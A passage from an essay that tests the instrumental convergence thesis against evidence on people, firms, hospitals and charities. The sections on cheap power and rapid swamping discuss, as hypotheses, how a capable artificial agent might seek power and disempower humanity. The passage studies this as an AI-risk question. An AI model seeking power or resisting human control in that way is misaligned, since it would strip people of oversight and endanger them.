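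A principal who cared only about the payments should have valued both gambles equally. On average, the 69 principals valued the gamble from delegating 16.7 percent more highly. So a principal who valued her own gamble at 100 points had required one worth about 117 before she would let the agent decide. This premium was positive for 83 percent of principals, and it roughly doubled when the researchers doubled the stakes.

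The premium that principals put on deciding was smallest when their interests conflicted most with the agent's, whereas for people who enjoy getting their way over others it should be largest then. The researchers suggest that deciding is more comfortable when the decision is also good for the other person. They acknowledge that their method can't separate McClelland's need for power from a need for autonomy.

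Pikulina and Tergiman designed a game that separates the desire for power over others from the desire for autonomy. Player A and player B each receive $12.30 unless A pays for the right to set B's payment anywhere from nothing to $16.30. The price varies from round to round, up to $2, and in one round A receives 25 cents for taking the right. A's own payment never depends on B, so buying the right gives her no extra autonomy.

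A might still pay because she wants to raise or lower B's earnings. In the second part of the game, she therefore chooses between the outcome she had bought and the equal split, but cannot set the amount herself. She should pay again if she wanted that outcome, and keep her money if she had paid for the act of choosing. About 28 percent of participants valued only the power to choose, and about 8 percent valued both the power and the outcome. About 47 percent never paid in either part, as standard economic theory predicts.

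People who valued only the power gave up more than 10 percent of their potential earnings for it. Some of them then treated B generously and others did not, whereas participants who cared about the outcome nearly always gave B the maximum. Hardly anyone paid for power when a charity took B's place, or when A could only have a computer set B's payment at random. So the attraction seems to be personally deciding what happens to another person.

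Gomez-Martinez and Herz tested a more varied group, recruiting 1,800 people online in the United States, Mexico, Britain, Germany, Poland and Portugal. Each participant chose how to divide points between two strangers, and her own payment did not depend on the division. The researchers adjusted the options until they found an equal and an unequal division that she liked equally well. They then asked whether she would pay to choose between the two herself or would rather leave the choice to someone else. Since she liked both equally, she had no practical reason to pay. Her choice was also private, so it could not bring her prestige.

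Of the 1,514 people for whom they could find such a pair, 41.4 percent paid to keep the decision, 39.8 percent would pay nothing either way, and 18.8 percent paid to avoid it. Those who wanted the power gave up an average of 8.2 percent of their endowment for it. They also tended to care less about equality and to view strong leaders and army rule more favourably. Men and women did not differ.

These last two experiments are good evidence that a large minority of people like power over others for its own sake, at least when it costs them little and is harmless. The desire for power is therefore partly a built-in motive, so, like the desire for status, it is only weak support for instrumental convergence. The experiments provide little evidence about the other participants, because the researchers deliberately made power useless. A person who would not pay for it there might still pursue it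 when it would get her something she wants.

### How many people want to lead

Outside the laboratory, authority usually brings money and longer hours. In the consulting firm Deloitte's *2025 Gen Z and Millennial Survey* of more than 23,000 people in 44 countries, only 6 percent of Gen Z respondents said their primary career goal was to reach a leadership position. Because the figure counts only primary goals, it may leave out people who mainly want financial independence but are quite willing to manage others along the way.

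A survey reported in 2014 by the American job site CareerBuilder found that about a third of workers aspired to a leadership position and only 7 percent to senior management. Around half of those who did not want to lead said they were satisfied where they were, and about a third did not want to sacrifice their work-life balance.

Political office attracts fewer people still. The political scientists Jennifer Lawless and Richard Fox surveyed more than 4,000 American high-school and college students for *Running from Office* (2015), and found that about nine in ten had no interest in ever running. They attribute this largely to the students' disgust with politics. Such students may still want to change the country, just not by campaigning, so a lack of political ambition does not necessarily mean a lack of interest in influence.

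### Bands that restrain would-be rulers

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that people are inclined to dominate when they can, but also resent being dominated. In small mobile bands of foragers, the resentful majority joins forces against anyone who tries to take charge. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the rank and file dominate the person who would otherwise dominate them. His explanation does not require most people to lack the desire for power.

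When a man tries to give orders, the others usually start with gossip and ridicule. If he persists, they ignore him or move away, and in extreme cases they expel or kill him. Hunting weapons help them kill even a very strong man, who is vulnerable while he sleeps. Some groups act before anyone misbehaves. The anthropologist Richard Lee described how the !Kung of southern Africa belittle a successful hunter's kill, complaining that it is hardly worth carrying home, to keep him from thinking of himself as a chief.

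In Boehm's account, each member gives up a small chance of ruling in return for near certainty that nobody will rule her. This is a sensible exchange for people who want autonomy more than power, as Lammers and his colleagues think most people do. An observer who saw nobody giving orders in such a band could therefore wrongly conclude that nobody there wanted to.

Boehm's evidence is limited because it comes mainly from descriptions of foragers from the last two centuries, many of whom lived on land that farmers did not want. Foragers on the Northwest Coast of North America, where people could control rich fishing sites and store the catch, had hereditary nobles and slaves. People's dislike of being dominated did not prevent this, so levelling also seems to depend on conditions that make it hard for one person to control something the others need.

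### The bank and the universe

Many people would deny that only their neighbours stop them from becoming tyrants. Thorstad says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He admits that he sometimes compromises on these principles, but says he would not abandon them even for a great gain.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives her own wish for some good romance as an example. She does not think that trying to take over the universe is the best way to find it, and her reason is practical rather than moral. She thinks having the universe would help if getting it took no effort. But getting it would be extraordinarily hard, and for almost any human goal the benefit is nowhere near worth the effort.

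Both examples describe people who leave a useful means alone, but a change in circumstances would affect them differently. Grace's reason depends on what the person would have to give up, whereas Thorstad has already assumed that he would not be caught. To predict what people would do with a much better opportunity, we need to know which kind of reason is more common.

Whether people seek power clearly depends on what they would have to give up for it. This is the obvious explanation for the workers who turned down promotion to protect their evenings. It probably also depends on their odds of success, or at least on what they believe those odds to be. In *It Takes a Candidate* (2005), Lawless and Fox surveyed Americans in the professions from which most politicians come. Women were less likely than men with similar credentials to think themselves qualified for office, and less likely to have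 considered running.

Other people don't seek power because they already have what they wanted. About half of the reluctant workers in CareerBuilder's survey gave this reason. Bain and Bongiorno's imaginary lottery is stronger evidence, since most people passed up a larger prize that would have cost them nothing. The top prize of $100 billion would also have brought a great deal of power.

Experiments on paying for power are best at measuring temperament. In Gomez-Martinez and Herz's study, the participant's decision was certain to take effect and nobody could resist it, yet nearly three in five participants either would not pay to make the decision or paid to avoid it. Cost, poor odds and fear of others can't explain that. Some who paid to avoid the decision may have disliked being responsible for a stranger's loss, which is closer to a moral objection than to indifference.

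Competing values are harder to observe, because people who behave well may only be afraid of punishment. *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019) comes close to observing them. Alain Cohn and colleagues had assistants hand in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets to employees at hotels, banks and other places in 40 countries. The employees could easily have kept the wallets, but they contacted the owner in about 40 percent of cases when the wallet held no money and about 51 percent when it held some. If employees had considered only the money they would give up, the rate should have fallen. This supports Thorstad's view of people like himself, although most of the wallets with money held little more than $13, and about half of the employees who received one did not report it.

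Grace also suggests that people may not pursue their goals consistently enough for the argument to apply. A person can push towards a goal in many situations without seizing every opportunity to advance it. Most people looking for romance have presumably never considered whether ruling the universe would help them enough to be worth the effort. They use familiar ways of meeting someone and do not think to look for unusual ones.

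### If power became cheap

Grace herself raises the objection that an artificial agent might find it much easier to take over the world than she would. She accepts that it would probably be easier, but asks whether the difference would be large enough to turn takeover from a laughable plan into the best way to pursue nearly every goal. She regards this as an empirical question that the usual argument does not settle.

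The reply is still serious, because greater capability would weaken several of the restraints at once. Taking power would be easier, more likely to succeed and harder for others to resist. Evidence that people don't seek power because it is hard to get, or because their neighbours would stop them, therefore gives little reassurance about an agent that could get it easily. Joe Carlsmith's framework for when power-seeking is rational covers this case in more detail.

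Values that compete with the desire for power need not weaken as an agent becomes more capable. Learning to open safes does not make someone willing to rob a bank if they were unwilling before. But values only restrain an agent if they outweigh what it stands to gain. Thorstad calls it "rapid swamping" when an agent values some achievable goal so highly that the goal outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity. He doubts that the usual arguments show that such agents are likely. Evidence from humans can't settle whether such agents are likely, because people acquire their concern for others through a shared biology and upbringing, and few face a temptation that large.

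### Kings and conquerors

Rulers who already have great power have often sought more. Alexander the Great inherited Macedon, conquered the Persian Empire and kept going into India, although by then he ruled far more than he could use for most ordinary purposes. He turned back in 326 BC because his soldiers refused to go any further.

Alexander's behavior doesn't show that most people would act the same way in his place. People who reach the top have usually competed for it, and those who wanted it most were more likely to enter the contest and to do what winning required. Suppose that one adult in a hundred would do almost anything to rule, and that each of them is a thousand times as likely to succeed as anyone else. About 91 percent of rulers would then come from that 1 percent. Chroniclers add a further bias, since they write more about conquerors than about kings who stayed at home. But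 even if few people have a strong desire to rule, those few can determine what happens to everyone else.

Heirs are a better sample, because many of them received power without having to seek it. Their desire for it varies a good deal. Henry VI of England became king as a baby, showed little interest in ruling as an adult and lost the throne. The emperor Charles V gave up his crowns in the 1550s and retired to live beside a monastery in Spain. Other heirs expanded their kingdoms as eagerly as any usurper. But heirs still differ from ordinary people, because they grew up expecting to rule, among courtiers who depended on their doing so.

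A king who does not enjoy power may also hold on to it because giving it up is dangerous. After Richard II of England gave up his throne in 1399, his successor kept him in prison, where he died within months. A deposed king is a threat to the new one for as long as he lives, so a ruler who would be happy to retire may not be able to do so safely. Any goal that requires him to be alive then gives him a reason to stay in power.

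## Why business firms grow, and why many do not

Shareholders own a large company and managers run it, and they may want different things, so the company's growth may serve the goals of one group, both or neither. Economists have given three main explanations for growth. Owners may want it because it brings profit, managers may want it for reasons of their own, or competition may have removed the firms that failed to grow. Charities and companies with a social mission are a separate case.

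### Owners, managers and competitors

Owners have two good reasons to expand. Larger firms can often make each unit at a lower cost, an effect economists call economies of scale. A brewery that doubles every dimension of a tank needs about four times as much steel but can brew eight times as much beer. Size can also bring market power, the ability to charge more because customers have few other sellers. If growth is only a means to profit, owners should stop expanding when it no longer adds to profit.

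William Baumol argued in *Business Behavior, Value and Growth* (1959) that managers pursue sales rather than profit once profit is high enough to satisfy shareholders. Robin Marris proposed in *The Economic Theory of 'Managerial' Capitalism* (1964) that managers want fast growth but fear of takeover restrains them, because a firm that gives up too much profit becomes cheap to buy. Michael Jensen wrote in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986) that managers of growing firms control more resources, tend to earn more as sales rise, and have new posts to offer junior managers who expect promotion.

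Growth can also make a manager harder to replace, as Shleifer and Vishny point out in *Management entrenchment*. Suppose a railway's chief executive can earn 1 percent more profit than anyone who might replace her. Dismissing her would cost a railway that makes $100 million a year about $1 million a year, and one that makes $1 billion about $10 million. So she has a reason to spend spare cash on expanding the railway even when shareholders would do better with a dividend.

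The third explanation is selection by competition. In the earlier example, it left only the thrifty restaurants open, whatever their owners wanted. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which had petrol stations. Before long, only the travellers on that road would still be moving, and an observer might take them for good planners. Milton Friedman used a similar argument in 1953 to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit. He thought that firms far from the maximum would lose resources, so the rest would behave "as if" their managers had solved an economist's equations, even though managers do not. Such selection explains growth only where larger firms are more likely to survive.

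### Baumol's manager

Suppose a firm can sell Q units at a price of 100 − Q each, and each unit costs 20 to make. Its revenue is Q(100 − Q) and its profit is Q(80 − Q).

| Units sold (Q) | Price | Revenue | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 60 | 2,400 | 1,600 |
| 45 | 55 | 2,475 | 1,575 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,500 |

Profit peaks at 40 units and revenue at 50. An owner who wants profit would choose 40, while a manager who cares only about revenue would choose 50. If shareholders will replace her when profit falls below 1,575, she can sell anywhere from 35 to 45 units and keep her job. She chooses 45, where revenue is 75 higher and profit 25 lower than at 40 units.

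An outsider could not infer her motive from the firm's size, because an owner who wanted only profit would also choose 45 if each unit cost 10 to make instead of 20. A better test is to change something that affects only the manager's choice of output. If the government charged the firm a flat fee of 16 a year, the owner would still choose 40, because the fee is the same at every level of output. The manager would need a profit of 1,591 before the fee to satisfy her shareholders, so she would have to cut output to 43.

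She can pursue size only because shareholders accept less than the maximum profit. If they insisted on a profit of 1,600, she would have to sell 40 units, as the owner would. Even without shareholders to satisfy, she would stop at 50, because selling more would require price cuts that reduced revenue. So a manager who wants sales for their own sake would not necessarily want the firm to grow without limit.

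### Oil companies with money to spare

Jensen expected managers to have the most discretion in firms with a large "free cash flow", the cash left after a firm has funded every project that earns more than its cost of capital. Managers who worked only for shareholders would pay this cash out to them, while managers who wanted larger firms would keep it and spend it on projects that earn less than their cost of capital.

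Jensen found a good example in the American oil industry. Crude oil prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s. Consumption then fell, and the industry had too much capacity but very high profits. In 1984 the ten largest oil companies had a cash flow of $48.5 billion, 28 percent of the total for the 200 leading firms in a business magazine's survey. Managers kept exploring for oil, although by estimates Jensen cites, each dollar spent produced discoveries and improvements worth 90 cents or less. They also bought companies in industries they knew little about. Mobil bought the retailer Marcor, for example, and Exxon bought an office equipment maker.

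Share prices give a rough test of whose interests this spending served. Jensen cites a study by John McConnell and Chris Muscarella, who found that oil companies' shares tended to fall between 1975 and 1981 when the companies announced more spending on exploration. When industrial firms announced more investment, their shares tended to rise. So investors seem to have thought that growth usually served shareholders in industrial firms but not in oil firms.

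This fits the managerial explanation well, but it doesn't rule out an honest mistake. Many people in the 1970s expected oil prices to keep rising, and some managers may have thought the wells would be profitable. Jensen himself blames the failed acquisitions partly on bad luck. But a mistake would not explain why managers were reluctant to change course once the returns were poor. In *The Modern Industrial Revolution, Exit, and the Failure of Internal Control Systems* (1993), Jensen argued more generally that companies' internal controls had failed to deal with excess capacity and the need to shrink.

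Jensen also cites Gordon Donaldson's 1984 study of 12 large American companies. Donaldson concluded that their managers were maximising "corporate wealth", meaning the cash, credit and other purchasing power that management could use for its plans. This is close to what we would expect from Bostrom's thesis. But the sample is small, and the managers may have shared personal motives, such as pay and power, whatever their firms' official aims.

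Selection can change the average firm even when no individual firm changes. In Alchian's example, wages rise but every firm keeps the same number of workers. Firms that already used little labour have lower costs and survive more often, so the average firm comes to use less labour. To separate selection from reasoning, we therefore have to follow individual firms. If owners expand because scale is profitable, they should cut back when it stops being profitable, whereas under selection firms may carry on as before while the mix of survivors changes.

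### Owners who want to stay small

Most firms have no separate class of managers, so their owners' ambitions matter more. *What Do Small Businesses Do?* (Hurst and Pugsley, 2011) used a survey of 1,214 people who were starting a business, identified by screening 31,845 Americans. Only 24.3 percent wanted the business to be as large as possible, rather than a size they could manage alone or with a few key employees. The median founder expected to have four employees after five years, and the 90th percentile was 29.

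About half of the founders gave a nonfinancial reason for starting the business, such as being their own boss or setting their own hours, while 34 percent said they wanted income. Founders could give two reasons, so some gave both kinds. A founder who wants to be left alone has a reason to stay small, because every new employee or lender has a claim on her time. Staying small for this reason fits the earlier evidence that many people want authority mainly for autonomy.

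A founder's trade also limits how much growth would help her. Hurst and Pugsley found that two-thirds of American firms with fewer than 20 employees belonged to just 40 narrow industries, including plumbing, dentistry, law and restaurants. A dentist with fifty employees is not obviously better off than one with five. But the economist John Haltiwanger stressed in his comments on the paper that the same industries also contain large firms. A corner shop and a supermarket chain are both in retail, so a founder's trade alone can't explain why most shopkeepers stay small.

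New firms' actual growth matched these modest plans. Among 2,617 firms that started in 2004 and survived through 2008, 42 percent had added staff over the last three of those years, but only about 11 percent had added more than five employees and 4 percent more than ten. Lack of customers or credit must have held some back, but the founders' answers suggest that many never intended to grow much.

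Established owners sound more ambitious. In the 2011 *National Small Business Poll* by NFIB, an American small-business lobby, 72 percent of owners wanted to add employees within five years, 18 percent wanted no change and 6 percent wanted to shrink. The most common wish was for one to four more employees, and 24 percent of owners only wanted to replace staff lost over the previous three years, which included a severe recession. The two surveys are compatible if most owners want to grow somewhat but few want to grow as much as they can.

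So the typical owner does not have a general drive to grow without limit, but the owners who matter most to the economy still could. In 2007, firms with fewer than 20 employees made up 90 percent of American firms with paid staff but employed only about 20 percent of the workers. A small number of ambitious founders and managers can therefore control most business activity, much as a few people with a strong desire to rule can determine who governs everyone else.

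### Firms that hand resources back

Many large companies regularly reduce the resources they control by returning cash to shareholders. They do this through dividends, which go to all shareholders in proportion to their shares, and buybacks, in which the company buys shares from those willing to sell. *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts* (2025) reports that companies in the "distribution phase" of their life, when they return money to investors, account for most of the value and earnings of public stock markets.

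Some companies go further and split up. General Electric, once the most valuable company in the world, divided into three between 2023 and 2024. A solvent firm can also close down, sell what it owns and distribute the proceeds. Shareholders of UV Industries, an American conglomerate, voted to do this in 1979, and the company sold its electrical business, oil properties and remaining assets to different buyers.

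If we treat the company as the agent, these cases count against the idea that agents generally hold on to resources and try to survive. But a shareholder who receives a dividend still has the money and will often invest it in another company. She has decided that this company is no longer the best place for her money. These cases are therefore good evidence that people treat a firm's size as a means to something else, but not that anyone's desire for wealth has a limit.

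Firms may also pay out cash because someone forces them to. Jensen describes how the oil companies Phillips and Unocal bought back large numbers of shares and cut their spending when they faced takeover. Arco made similar changes voluntarily. Shareholders in the three companies gained between 20 and 35 percent of the firm's market value. This suggests that the earlier spending had been bad for shareholders, although tax savings from the new debt may account for part of the gain. The managers of Phillips and Unocal gave up resources because they might otherwise have lost control of the firm, not because they had reached satiation.

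Debt can impose similar discipline without a hostile bidder. Managers can cut a dividend in a bad year, but if they stop paying interest, lenders can take the firm to bankruptcy court. Jensen argued that when a firm borrows to buy back shares, it commits its managers to paying out future cash before they can spend it on expansion.

### How long listed companies last

Most companies that reach the stock market do not last long, though we might expect them to if companies had a strong and effective drive to survive. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) studied 26,561 companies listed in North America between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a financial database and as dead when it stopped reporting them. The typical half-life was about ten years, with estimates from 7 to 12 depending on the method. At that rate,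 of 1,000 companies that listed this year, about 500 would remain after ten years, 250 after twenty and 31 after fifty.

Few of these deaths were business failures. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1 percent, bankruptcy for 4.5 percent and liquidation for 3.5 percent. Many of the others left the stock exchange or were classed as miscellaneous. A company that merges may keep its factories, staff and brands, so its "death" is less final than an animal's. But it no longer makes its own decisions, and shareholders often readily accept that loss of control when the price is good.

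Daepp and colleagues also found that a company's risk of disappearing in a given year hardly depended on its age. This is a little surprising, because if competition steadily removes firms that are bad at surviving, older companies should be safer. The result isn't decisive, since older companies might be better at surviving but also slower to adapt, and the two effects could cancel out. The statistical fit also suggested that a few companies may last much longer than expected if the risk were constant.

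Companies that were larger when they entered the database tended to last longer. This somewhat supports the idea that size helps a firm survive, although those companies may have been large because they already had good products or good managers.

### Why competition for profit may not favour survival

Friedman's argument suggests that competition leaves firms that behave as if they were maximising profit, but those firms need not be trying to survive. A bakery that makes a good profit for thirty years is not forced out by competition, yet it may still close when its owner retires because she never needed it to outlast her career.

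Profitable methods can also spread without the firm that invented them. Alchian compared imitation to heredity, since business people copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common. If other bakers copy the owner's recipes and opening hours, her way of running a bakery may become common even after her bakery has closed. An animal's traits usually spread through its descendants or those of its relatives, so the comparison between firms and organisms is weak here.

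Maximising profit can make a firm less likely to survive, as Dutta and Radner (1999) show in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*. In their model, a firm's earnings are uncertain, and the firm fails if its capital runs out. Owners can leave earnings in the firm as protection against losses, but then they can't spend that money or invest it elsewhere. Each extra dollar of capital also adds less to future earnings than the one before. Once capital passes a certain level, owners therefore get the greatest return by withdrawing everything the firm earns.

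A simpler example shows why this policy eventually forces a firm to close. Suppose a firm has a reserve of $3 million and closes if the reserve falls to zero. Each year it has a 60 percent chance of gaining $1 million and a 40 percent chance of losing $1 million. If the owners take out everything above $3 million, then whenever the reserve is at $3 million there is a 6.4 percent chance that the firm will lose money in each of the next three years. Sooner or later this will happen, so the firm is certain to close. If the owners leave every gain in the firm, it has about a 70 percent chance of never closing, because the reserve tends to grow too large for a run of losses to use up. In Dutta and Radner's model, owners can take a steady income and still give the firm a chance of lasting forever, provided the income is less than the firm earns on average.

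Dutta and Radner conclude that if new firms behave in sufficiently varied ways, almost none of the survivors will eventually be profit maximisers. This is nearly the reverse of Friedman's conclusion. Alchian's claim is safer, because he said only that survivors must make some profit. He compared competition to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs.

In the model, selection can favour hoarding, because the oldest firms would be those that kept more money than their owners' returns could justify. In practice, other investors may interrupt this process by taking over the firm. Jensen expected firms with a lot of idle cash to attract takeovers, which Dutta and Radner leave out of their main model. The result also depends on good business methods being hard to copy. If anyone could instantly reproduce the most productive firm, investors would fund only owners who maximised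 profit.

### Why famous companies mislead

Large, old companies come to mind most easily, but they are a poor sample for judging whether firms in general seek growth and survival. Every large company was once smaller, so a list of large companies includes only firms that grew.

Such a list can also make growth look safer than it is. Suppose 1,000 firms borrow heavily to expand and another 1,000 stay small. Twenty years later, 50 of the first group are giants and the rest are bankrupt, while 300 of the second group are still trading. The survival rate is 5 percent for the firms that expanded and 30 percent for those that stayed small. But someone who studied only the giants would find that all of them had expanded aggressively, and might conclude that this is how firms survive.

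A firm can survive for a long time by luck, so its age is not good evidence of skill or determination. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss draws level. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and if the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen would remain after a thousand years. So before we credit a century-old company with a will to survive, we need to know how many similar companies started at the same time.

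Even a large database can have this problem. Daepp and colleagues noticed that almost no companies in theirs died during its first 20 years, and that every company present in 1950 had lasted at least 19 years. The early records probably left out many companies that had failed, so the researchers repeated their analysis using only data from 1975 onwards and got similar results. But their sample still begins with companies that had done well enough to list their shares, which most businesses never do.

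## Whether organisations with different missions come to behave alike

Most business owners want profit, so similar behaviour among their firms is weak evidence for instrumental convergence. A Catholic hospital, an investor-owned hospital and a polio charity have different missions, so comparing them is a stronger test.

Their staff may not be working for those missions, though. A hospital administrator may want a good salary and a new building whoever owns the hospital. So we need to know how organisations use money, as well as whether they seek it.

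### Hospitals with and without shareholders

For-profit, nonprofit and government hospitals in the United States often treat similar patients and deal with the same insurers. For-profit hospitals can distribute their profits to shareholders. Nonprofits can't, but they pay no tax on their surpluses and can receive donations. *What drives different treatment choices?* summarises the economist Joseph Newhouse's theory that nonprofit hospitals try to maximise the quantity and quality of their care rather than their profit.

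Duggan's *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (2000) compared for-profit, private nonprofit and government hospitals after California changed hospital financing to improve care for the poor. Duggan found that managers of private nonprofits responded to the new financial incentives as strongly as managers of for-profit hospitals, and were no more altruistic. The extra public spending did not improve the health of poor patients. Government hospitals behaved differently, which Duggan attributes to their "soft budget constraint", meaning that their owner covers their losses. Such an owner can also cut the subsidy when the hospital earns more, and managers who can't keep extra income have little reason to pursue it. We would expect this difference if hospitals seek money as a means.

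A hospital merger in California shows what nonprofits did when they had less competition. In March 1990 Dominican, a nonprofit Catholic hospital, bought the only other hospital in the city of Santa Cruz and soon turned it into a nursing and rehabilitation centre. Its only remaining rival in the county was Watsonville Community, a locally sponsored nonprofit. Some economists expected hospitals like Watsonville to behave rather like consumer cooperatives, with little interest in overcharging their sponsors.

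Vita and Sacher (2001), in *The Competitive Effects of Not-for-Profit Hospital Mergers*, compared prices for privately insured patients at Dominican and Watsonville with prices at 16 similar hospitals elsewhere in California. They estimate that the merger raised the price of an admission by about $1,005 at Dominican and about $672 at Watsonville. Average prices over the whole period were about $4,430 and $3,900 respectively. Estimated costs rose much less. Better care at Dominican might have justified its higher price, but it would not explain the increase at Watsonville.

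Neither estimate is quite statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and an earthquake shortly before the merger complicates the comparison. But Simpson and Shin also found that nonprofit hospitals charge more when they have more market power, which suggests that an organisation without shareholders can still take advantage of weak competition.

### What the extra money is for

Higher prices could help a charitable hospital treat the poor. Suppose an operation costs $1,000 to perform. A hospital that charges five insured patients $1,200 each can afford to treat a sixth for free. If a rival offers the insured patients the operation for $1,050, they may leave, and the first hospital can then no longer pay for the free one. A hospital that wants to treat the poor and a hospital that wants to enrich its shareholders therefore both have reason to want less competition, and we could tell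 them apart only by how they spent the proceeds.

Capps, Carlton and David (2017), in *Antitrust Treatment of Nonprofits*, compared nonprofit and for-profit hospitals using California data from 2001 to 2011. If nonprofits wanted market power to help the poor, their charity care should have increased more than that of for-profits when competition fell. The researchers found no evidence of this, whether they measured charity care in dollars or by the amount of inpatient care for uninsured patients. Nor did nonprofits become more likely than for-profits to offer unprofitable services. Over the period, nonprofits had 65 percent of hospital beds but provided 55 percent of inpatient care for the uninsured, while government hospitals had 16 percent of beds and provided 34 percent of that care.

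Nonprofit hospitals seek revenue much as for-profit hospitals do, but their charitable aims don't seem to explain what they do with additional market power. Capps and his colleagues mention other possible uses for the money, including benefits for administrators and wasteful competition over things other than price. If administrators at both kinds of hospital mainly want these things, the hospitals' goals differ less than their legal forms suggest, and comparing them is a weaker test of whether organisations with different missions come to behave alike.

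Ownership makes some difference to which services hospitals offer. Healthcare Dive reports that in a 2022 study by Jill Horwitz and Austin Nichols, for-profit hospitals were 31.5 percent more likely to offer a profitable service than an unprofitable one, compared with 27.3 percent for nonprofits and 22.2 percent for government hospitals. For-profits were significantly less likely to offer emergency psychiatric care or treatment for drug addiction. Horwitz had earlier examined more than 30 services in *Does Corporate Ownership Matter?* and concluded that different objectives explained such patterns better than unequal access to capital. This is some evidence that hospitals' missions affect which services they offer, although all three types favour profitable services.

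Even a sincere charity needs income. After the stock market collapsed in 2008, nonprofit hospitals cut unprofitable services that mainly helped poor patients, according to researchers quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *For-profit urban hospitals less likely to carry unprofitable service lines*. Nonprofit hospitals also seek political influence, though they spend less on it than for-profit ones. *Patterns of Federal Lobbying by the Hospital Industry* counts 295 hospitals and health systems that reported lobbying the federal government in 2024, of which 270 were nonprofit. The nonprofits spent about $202,000 each on average, compared with about $688,000 for the for-profit systems.

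### After the cause is won

Once a charity has achieved its goal, we can see whether it wanted money and survival only as means.

Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to eliminate polio. It later took the name of its fundraising campaign, the March of Dimes. By 1954, according to PBS, it was receiving nearly half of all donations to American health charities, although polio was a smaller threat to public health than heart disease or cancer. The foundation paid for much of the research behind the Salk vaccine of 1955, and within a few years polio was becoming rare in the United States.

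The sociologist David Sills studied the foundation's volunteers for *The Volunteers* (1957), when success against polio was already in sight. Engage's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* notes that somebody had to decide what to do with their energy and devotion once the job was done. Sills found that many volunteers valued the foundation for more than its work on polio, and he expected it to find another cause. In 1958 it turned to birth defects, among other conditions. Decades later, Infection Control Today's *Polio Victory Remembered on 50th Anniversary of Salk Vaccine Field Trials* described the foundation's $75 million campaign against premature birth.

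The foundation kept its organisation and replaced its goal. On Bostrom's argument, an agent that cared only about polio would do nearly the reverse, preserving the goal and having little use for survival once the disease was gone. The change of cause fits at least two explanations. Staff and volunteers may have come to value the foundation for itself, or for the company and standing it gave them. Or they may always have cared about children's health more broadly, in which case it would have been wasteful to dismantle a national network that could raise money from millions of people.

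Other organisations in a similar position have closed. Freedom to Marry, a campaign for same-sex marriage in the United States, achieved its main aim when the Supreme Court ruled in its favour in June 2015, and it shut down within about eight months. Its founder, Evan Wolfson, and many of its supporters also cared about other gay rights causes, but they left those to other groups.

Atlantic Philanthropies, the foundation of the duty-free retailer Chuck Feeney, chose to close while there were still good causes to fund. Feeney wanted to give his fortune away while he was alive, and the foundation's board decided in the early 2000s to spend the whole endowment. The foundation made its last grants in 2016 and closed in 2020, after giving away about $8 billion. Feeney thought that large gifts made now would do more good than small ones made forever. On this view, permanent survival has a drawback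 for a foundation, because it can't give away the money it needs to keep operating.

These closures show that organisations can deliberately give up resources and existence, but not how common this is. Many foundations intend to last forever, and charities that close tend to be forgotten, while one like the March of Dimes keeps sending letters. The cases also differ in who could decide. Feeney and a small board could bind Atlantic to a closing date, whereas the March of Dimes had thousands of local volunteers, many of whom wanted to carry on.

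### Copying, rules and training

Organisations may also grow alike for reasons that have little to do with their goals. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell set out this explanation in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983). They noticed that organisations in an established field, such as hospitals or universities, tend to become more similar over time, often without becoming more efficient, and they named three causes:

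- Coercive pressure comes from governments and from others on whom an organisation depends. A charity that takes public money, for example, has to keep accounts in the form that officials require.
- Imitation is common when people are unsure what works. Managers copy an organisation that seems successful, including habits that had nothing to do with its success.
- Professional norms spread through training. Managers with the same degrees, who read the same journals and move between the same employers, tend to solve problems in the same way.

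DiMaggio and Powell's explanation overlaps with instrumental convergence. Obeying the law is useful for many goals, as in Bostrom's example of the tax return, and so is looking respectable to donors. But if organisations converge because a means is useful, they should adopt it even where nobody has shown them how, and drop it when it stops helping. If they converge through imitation or training, they should copy useless practices as readily as useful ones, and how similar they are should depend on who knows whom. Two charities in different countries that both build up cash reserves after a bad year are probably responding to the same problem. If they also hire the same consultants and adopt the same slogans, DiMaggio and Powell have the better explanation.

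The hospital evidence partly fits each explanation. Nonprofits with more for-profit competitors nearby offer services more like those of for-profits. Horwitz and Nichols (2011) say in *Rural Hospital Ownership* that it is unclear whether these nonprofits are making up for revenue they lost when for-profits took the profitable patients, or whether some markets favour that behaviour. Imitation would produce the same pattern. Duggan's result is less ambiguous. Doctors and administrators in government hospitals have much the same training as those in private ones, but mainly the private hospitals, which could keep the money, changed their behaviour to get it. That favours incentives over shared training, although government hospitals also answer to different authorities.

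### OpenAI's need for capital

Two leading developers of advanced AI are a current example, because both began with missions that their founders placed above profit. OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and its backers pledged $1 billion. Its 2018 *Charter* repeated the aim of benefiting humanity but added that OpenAI would probably need substantial resources, and that it would have to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

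In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm, saying it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff. The arm's first investors could earn up to 100 times their money. In *Why OpenAI's Structure Must Evolve to Advance Our Mission* (2024), the company said that it again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors providing such large sums wanted conventional shares. It proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the business.

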